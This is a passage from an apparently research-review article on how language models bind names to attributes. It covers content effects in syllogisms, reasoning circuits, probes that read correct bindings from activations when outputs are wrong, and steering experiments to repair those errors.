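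The model typically kept all the new names in its solution, but in a few cases it restored the original ones. This happened when the automatic renaming had garbled the opening of the solution. In one problem, the renaming replaced both the variable "a" and the English article "a" with "coefalpha", producing phrases like "coefalpha randomly chosen point". The model often corrected the article without comment and also went back to the original variable names.

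Hao and colleagues see this behaviour as consistent with fragile bindings between the new names and the quantities they stand for. It could equally indicate strong bindings, because a model needs to know which quantity each new name represents to replace it correctly. The model might also have remembered the published problem or guessed the conventional letters.

### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

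In logic, renaming can make a believable argument absurd without affecting its validity. One example is the argument "All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are canines." Changing "labradors" to "canines" and "canines" to "cats" gives "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." Both arguments are valid, but only the first has a true conclusion.

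People are more likely to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion, which is one kind of content effect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues reported similar effects in language models in 2022 and published the work in a journal in 2024.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured content effects in ten models using 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, its accuracy depended strongly on whether the conclusion was true:

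| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The researchers define the content effect as the average advantage when truth and validity agree:

½[(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348

A model that ignored content would score 0, and one that judged validity entirely by the truth of the conclusion would score 1. Qwen2.5-32B mostly errs by accepting invalid arguments with plausible conclusions or rejecting valid arguments with implausible ones. We would expect this pattern if meaning overrides logic, but not if the model randomly failed to link the terms.

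### A syllogism circuit mixed with world knowledge

Using letters instead of words removes most of the content. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. It had to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C rather than B. Kim and colleagues used activation patching to trace the answer through the model:

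1. Early layers favour B, because the first premise says that all A are B and the model tends to repeat it.
2. Induction heads detect that B occurs in both premises and collect this information at the position of C.
3. A head in layer 11 attends from C to the second B and writes a signal that lowers B's score.
4. Later heads carry information about the terms to the end of the prompt, where the prediction changes from B to C.

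The suppressing head lowered the score of whichever letter it attended to, and did so for letters across the alphabet, so this step is largely independent of content. When Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", the model still needed the circuit, but other heads that carry knowledge about the world now also influenced the answer. A mechanism can therefore work the same way for every name while the model's answer still depends on the names. The token traces in the role codes of Llama-3.1 70B are different because the information about names is inside the abstract code itself.

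The circuit is also simpler than logical reasoning. The test compares only the scores of B and C, so a model can pass by rejecting the term that both premises share. Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, though attention heads contributed in more complicated ways in larger models. They conclude that models learn reasoning mechanisms that transfer between kinds of syllogism, but don't learn fully abstract rules of logic.

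### Overlap between validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the content effect at the last token before the model's answer. They defined a validity vector as the average difference between arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid, and a plausibility vector as the average difference between statements it judged true and those it judged false.

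The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models the researchers examined most closely (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Vectors for two unrelated yes-or-no judgements had similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity vector, so the overlap does not merely reflect a general code for a positive answer.

Steering the model by adding or subtracting the plausibility vector in some late layers reversed most of its judgements of validity, and the validity vector likewise reversed judgements of truth. Bertolazzi and colleagues then added a vector representing the difference between the two tasks. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 while accuracy stayed at about 82%.

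Across models and prompts, content effects were larger when overlap was greater. But overlap alone isn't enough to cause them, because written reasoning reduced the content effect across the models without significantly changing the overlap. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning first, the content effect fell to 0.096 and accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions rose from 60.9% to 93.1%.

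These results support the explanation that binding was overridden better than the explanation that information was lost, because the errors lean towards conclusions the model treats as plausible, and changing the plausibility direction can produce or reduce them. They don't rule out an earlier failure of binding. A model that hadn't properly linked the terms in the two premises might rely on how plausible the conclusion is, and so show the same bias. The experiments examined activations only at the last token, so they can't show whether those links were in place when the model gave a wrong answer.

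## Errors in which the correct binding is still readable inside the model

If a model outputs "Paris" instead of "Bangkok" as the city where Bob lives, it may never have linked Bob to Thailand, or it may have linked them but failed to use the link. Researchers distinguish these cases by checking whether the model's activations contain the correct binding when its output is wrong.

### Reading whole statements

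Feng and colleagues developed propositional probes, which turn activations into statements such as "lives in (Laura, France)". They tested the method on Tulu-2-13b, using passages about two people who each have a country, a favourite food and an occupation. Because a separate classifier for every possible statement would be impractical, they decoded the words and the links between them separately.

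A linear probe for names compares the vector at each token with a direction for each of 60 names. It outputs the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough. Three similar probes find countries, foods and occupations.

To read the links, the researchers needed to know which labels on names match which labels on countries. The earlier experiments on binding ID vectors had not established this. They erased the labels and looked for changes that would restore the binding:

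1. In a passage with two pairs, move both names' labels to their midpoint, and do the same with the countries' labels. The model can then only guess, so each correct answer has a probability of about 0.5.
2. Shift the first name in a direction x and the first country in a direction y. Shift the second pair in the opposite directions.
3. Measure F(x, y), the average probability of the correct country. If the model treats x and y as matching labels, F rises above 0.5.
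4. Calculate the second derivative of F with respect to x and y. This gives a matrix, and its 50 strongest directions form the binding subspace.

The similarity between two tokens is then

similarity(s, t) = Σ wᵢ² sᵢ tᵢ

where sᵢ and tᵢ are the tokens' components along direction i, and wᵢ is the strength of that direction. For each country, food or occupation, the method picks the name with the highest similarity. The category supplies the relation, so a country becomes "lives in" and an occupation becomes "works as".

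Swapping two names' components in this subspace swapped their countries in the model's answers. The swap worked in passages with three people, although the researchers had derived the subspace from passages with two people.

The word probes were trained on simple template sentences, and the whole method was also tested on stories and Spanish translations. The table compares the method's statements with the model's answers to direct questions. The score is the number of statements shared with the correct set, divided by the number that appear in either set.

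| Passage | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, with the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes got all six statements right for 97% of the simple passages, 55% of the stories and 26% of the Spanish ones.

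The last three rows show that a model can give wrong answers while its activations still contain the correct bindings. But Feng and colleagues caused these errors deliberately, and a model instructed to answer the opposite may need the correct binding to do so. Ordinary mistakes could have other causes.

Feng and colleagues' test of gender bias examines something closer to an ordinary mistake. The passages stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female occupations, sometimes against the stereotype. Both the model and the probes did worse when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the probes were less biased. The researchers infer that bias affects both how the model forms the binding and how it answers afterwards. Dai and colleagues applied their grid of entity and relation indices to the same kind of passage and also concluded that the grid could help monitor bindings.

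The method is less reliable with three people, because the similarity scores don't clearly separate the second from the third. It is also less accurate when the text introduces two people and then gives their countries in reverse order, getting both countries right in only 44% of passages, compared with 25% for independent guesses. In most of these errors, it assigned both countries to the same person.

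### Ordinary errors on lists of pairs

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked for correct bindings inside models that had made errors nobody deliberately caused. Each prompt listed eight noun-task pairs, such as "lamp: repair" (an invented example), followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairings changed with every prompt, so a model could not have learned the answer in training.

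The researchers trained a probe for each of 16 models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, to read the correct task from the last token of the question. They fitted each probe on one set of prompts, used a second set to choose which layer to read, and tested the probe on a third. Two models made too few errors to analyse. On the other 14 models' wrong answers, the probes' accuracy averaged 0.196 above the 0.125 expected from guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt.

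The probe therefore recovered the correct binding in about 32% of the errors, and some of those successes would be lucky guesses. The rate ranged from 8% in Pythia-410M to 65% in OPT-1.3B. In this task, then, the correct binding is still readable in some errors, but in most of them a linear probe can't recover it.

A probe might also succeed without reading any binding, for instance by detecting which tasks are in the prompt or which came last. To check this, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that relied on the presence or order of the tasks would give the same reading every time and be right once in eight. The actual accuracy averaged 0.371 above that level and exceeded it in 15 of the 16 models. The probe's reading therefore depends on which noun the question names.

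Disagreement between the probe and the model also served as a warning sign of errors. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, raising AUROC by 0.079. The probe's confidence alone gave no measurable improvement.

### Steering towards the probe's reading

If the probe is right when the model is wrong, its reading might be enough to correct the answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this in eight models, with six pairs and a longer stretch of filler. At one layer, they changed the vector h at the end of the question to

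h + 0.5‖h‖u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and u is the unit vector pointing from the average activation for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's reading. When the model's answer and the probe's reading agree, the method changes nothing. It never uses the correct answer, so it could in principle run on new prompts.

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 0.168 on average. The table shows five of them, and compares these results with steering towards the answer the researchers knew to be correct and with steering in a random direction.

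| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Repaired with correct target | Repaired with random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 94% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 54% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 100% | 18% |

Steering repaired about 44% of errors on average across the eight models. It also turned between 3% and 36% of correct answers into errors. In DeepSeek-Coder, even steering toward the correct target repaired few errors, so a better probe would not have helped much at that layer.

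In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed Pythia-1.4B through training. At step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer already repaired 239 of 298 errors, while steering towards the probe's reading repaired only 56. By the end of training, the two interventions repaired 241 and 174 of 271 errors, respectively. They are identical whenever the probe is right, so the difference between them comes entirely from the probe's wrong readings.

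Successful steering shows that the probe's reading can be useful, but not that steering repaired the model's own retrieval. The added vector points towards a particular task word and may just make that word more likely. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, found a clear case of this using sentences such as one about a doctor treating a nurse. They could steer Gemma-3-12B towards or away from naming the doctor as the one who gave the treatment. But this affected how well the model distinguished the two roles no more than similar steering for a profession absent from the sentence.

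### No answer or the wrong candidate

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use the term "procedural hallucination" for a wrong answer to a question that the prompt fully determines. One of their tasks sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and asks for KEY1. They compare the model's scores for about 50 candidate words with its scores for all other tokens, which separates two kinds of error:

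- The model fails to enter answer mode if its top token is not a candidate at all, such as a punctuation mark.
- It chooses the wrong candidate if it answers "banana".

In most of their difficult tests, the second kind was more common. It made up 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors with 256 tokens of filler and 97% with 1,024 tokens. However, this filler contained extra copies of the wrong value. When the filler was a single repeated token instead, all the errors at 1,024 tokens were failures to enter answer mode. The proportion of each kind therefore depends on the text between the binding and the question.

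The researchers then trained a probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B. When the model chose the wrong candidate after 256 tokens, the probe identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among all the candidates. But the prompt assigns only two values, so a probe that only detected which words were present could reach 50%. It could do better by learning to pick the first value, since the question is about the first key. The result would be stronger with a control like the one in *Legible Failures*, which changes the question but not the list.

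With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 39%. In a harder task, which assigned three values to the same key and asked for the first, the probe's accuracy was 35% at 256 tokens and 12% at 512. Guessing among the three would score 33%. These probes therefore give little evidence that the model still had the right binding at longer distances.

Karim and colleagues also restated the correct binding every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400. On the three-value task, it raised the score from 0% to 76%. With 2,048 tokens of filler, a Llama model's accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3%, which they attribute to the model no longer entering answer mode.

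Restating a binding repeats the answer closer to the question, so it would help whether the model had lost the first copy or had failed to retrieve it. Karim and colleagues describe controls with an irrelevant or incorrect restatement but report results only for the correct one. Ravulapalli and colleagues ran a more informative version, restating whatever their probe had read from the model. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.205 across six models, while restating a wrong binding in the same format lowered it. The improvement therefore came from information the probe had found in the activations.

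### Why corrections failed in medical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave models 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked whether each involved a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but each of the four correction methods fixed fewer than half of the missed hazards in both models tested.

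The most successful method added a single vector to the activations, pointing from the average activation for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. At its highest strength, it corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards (24%) and disrupted 4 of 65 correct detections. Another method adjusted 20 internal features, chosen from 3,695 associated with hazards, and changed no outcomes.

The gap between the probe and the model is probably smaller than it looks. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards the model reported, so the two aren't directly comparable. Basu and colleagues identified the model's detections by searching its replies for set phrases, and a better search raised that share from 45% to 73%.

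The probe's task may also have been easy. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer the researchers tested, which suggests that much of the answer can be predicted from a message's wording. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that detected only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

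The two steering experiments also differ in several ways:

| | Lists of pairs | Medical triage |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | a pair stated in the prompt | medical judgement about the case |
| Form of the answer | one word from a known set | a free-text reply |
| Steering direction | chosen for each error | the same for every case |
| Errors repaired | 10–67%, depending on the model | 24% at best |

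Any of these differences could matter, and neither group ran its method on the other's task. The results also overlap more than the studies' conclusions suggest. Ravulapalli and colleagues repaired 29% of errors in Qwen2.5-7B, the base version of the model that Basu and colleagues steered.

The form of the answer may be especially important, because methods that work on one-word answers may achieve much less when the model has to write a sentence. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied factual questions for which the correct first token was readable inside the model but another token won. In most of their models, raising the correct token's support to the level typical of successful answers made it the top choice in most failures. However, most of the full answers were still wrong.

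### What a probe can and cannot prove

With controls for simpler explanations, a probe can show that the activations contain the correct binding when the model's answer is wrong, but it can't show that the model uses that binding or where the error arose. The probe's accuracy is also an average over examples, so it can't show which correct readings were lucky guesses.

Ravulapalli and Chadha use an example to show how a probe can mislead. Suppose the correct answer is always A or B. A model gives A a score of 0 every time, and gives B a score of −1 if B is correct or −2 if A is correct. It will always answer A. Whenever it is wrong, a probe can read the correct answer from its activations. The output scores also contain the answer, because B scores −1 only when B is correct, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model lost the information on the way to the output. The model is wrong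 because it scores B below A even when B is correct.

A better test is to train one classifier on the model's final activations and another on its output scores. If the first is more accurate, information may have been lost between the activations and the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. The classifier trained on activations identified the right answer 14% of the time and the one trained on output scores 18%, so they found no advantage for the activations. With only 20 training examples for each possible answer, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

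Changing the input can provide evidence that a probe can't. In some of the small models in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026), the correct attribute stayed almost perfectly readable, but the models used the wrong slot in up to 87% of the cases that could distinguish the right slot from the wrong one. Changing the input confirmed that the answer depended on the wrong slot. This is good evidence of a retrieval error, at least in very small models.

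A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't read. In *Legible Failures*, the probes did little better than chance on errors when a later instruction had replaced the original binding. *Lost with a Map* (2026) also found that neither linear nor nonlinear probes reliably recovered the current value after an update, but it does not conclude that the models lacked this information. One possible reason, suggested by Oh and Demberg's box experiments, is that a model may compute an updated binding only when it retrieves the answer, which would leave little for a probe to read beforehand.

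### Probes and new names

None of these studies changed the names in a problem a model had solved and then looked inside the model for the correct binding when the new names led to a wrong answer. But the list experiments drew their words at random for each prompt, so their results don't depend on one particular name. Some also tested whether a probe still worked with new words.

Feng and colleagues derived the binding subspace from one group of names and countries and tested it on another, which suggests that the model encodes the link largely independently of the words. Their full method does depend on specific words, because its name probe can identify only 60 names. Alice is not one of them, so the method could not produce a correct statement about her even if it could read the link between her and France.

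Ravulapalli and colleagues trained their error detector on one vocabulary and tested it on new nouns and tasks without retraining. Across six models, its average AUROC advantage over the model's own confidence fell only slightly, from 0.120 to 0.110. This is encouraging for monitoring, but AUROC measures how well the detector ranks answers, so the result does not show whether renaming damages the bindings.

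Other probes transfer badly. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes to read who did what to whom from the end of a sentence. The probes were at least 97% accurate on word pairs from training, such as doctor and nurse. When the researchers left one pair out of training and tested on it, accuracy fell to 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute the below-chance result to the design of the test. When probes read from the word for the person instead, accuracy on new pairs was 59–64%.

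A probe trained on the original names might fail after renaming even if the model bound the new names correctly, making the binding seem lost. Researchers could guard against this by first checking that the probe works on renamed problems the model still answers correctly, and then applying it to problems where renaming made the answer wrong.
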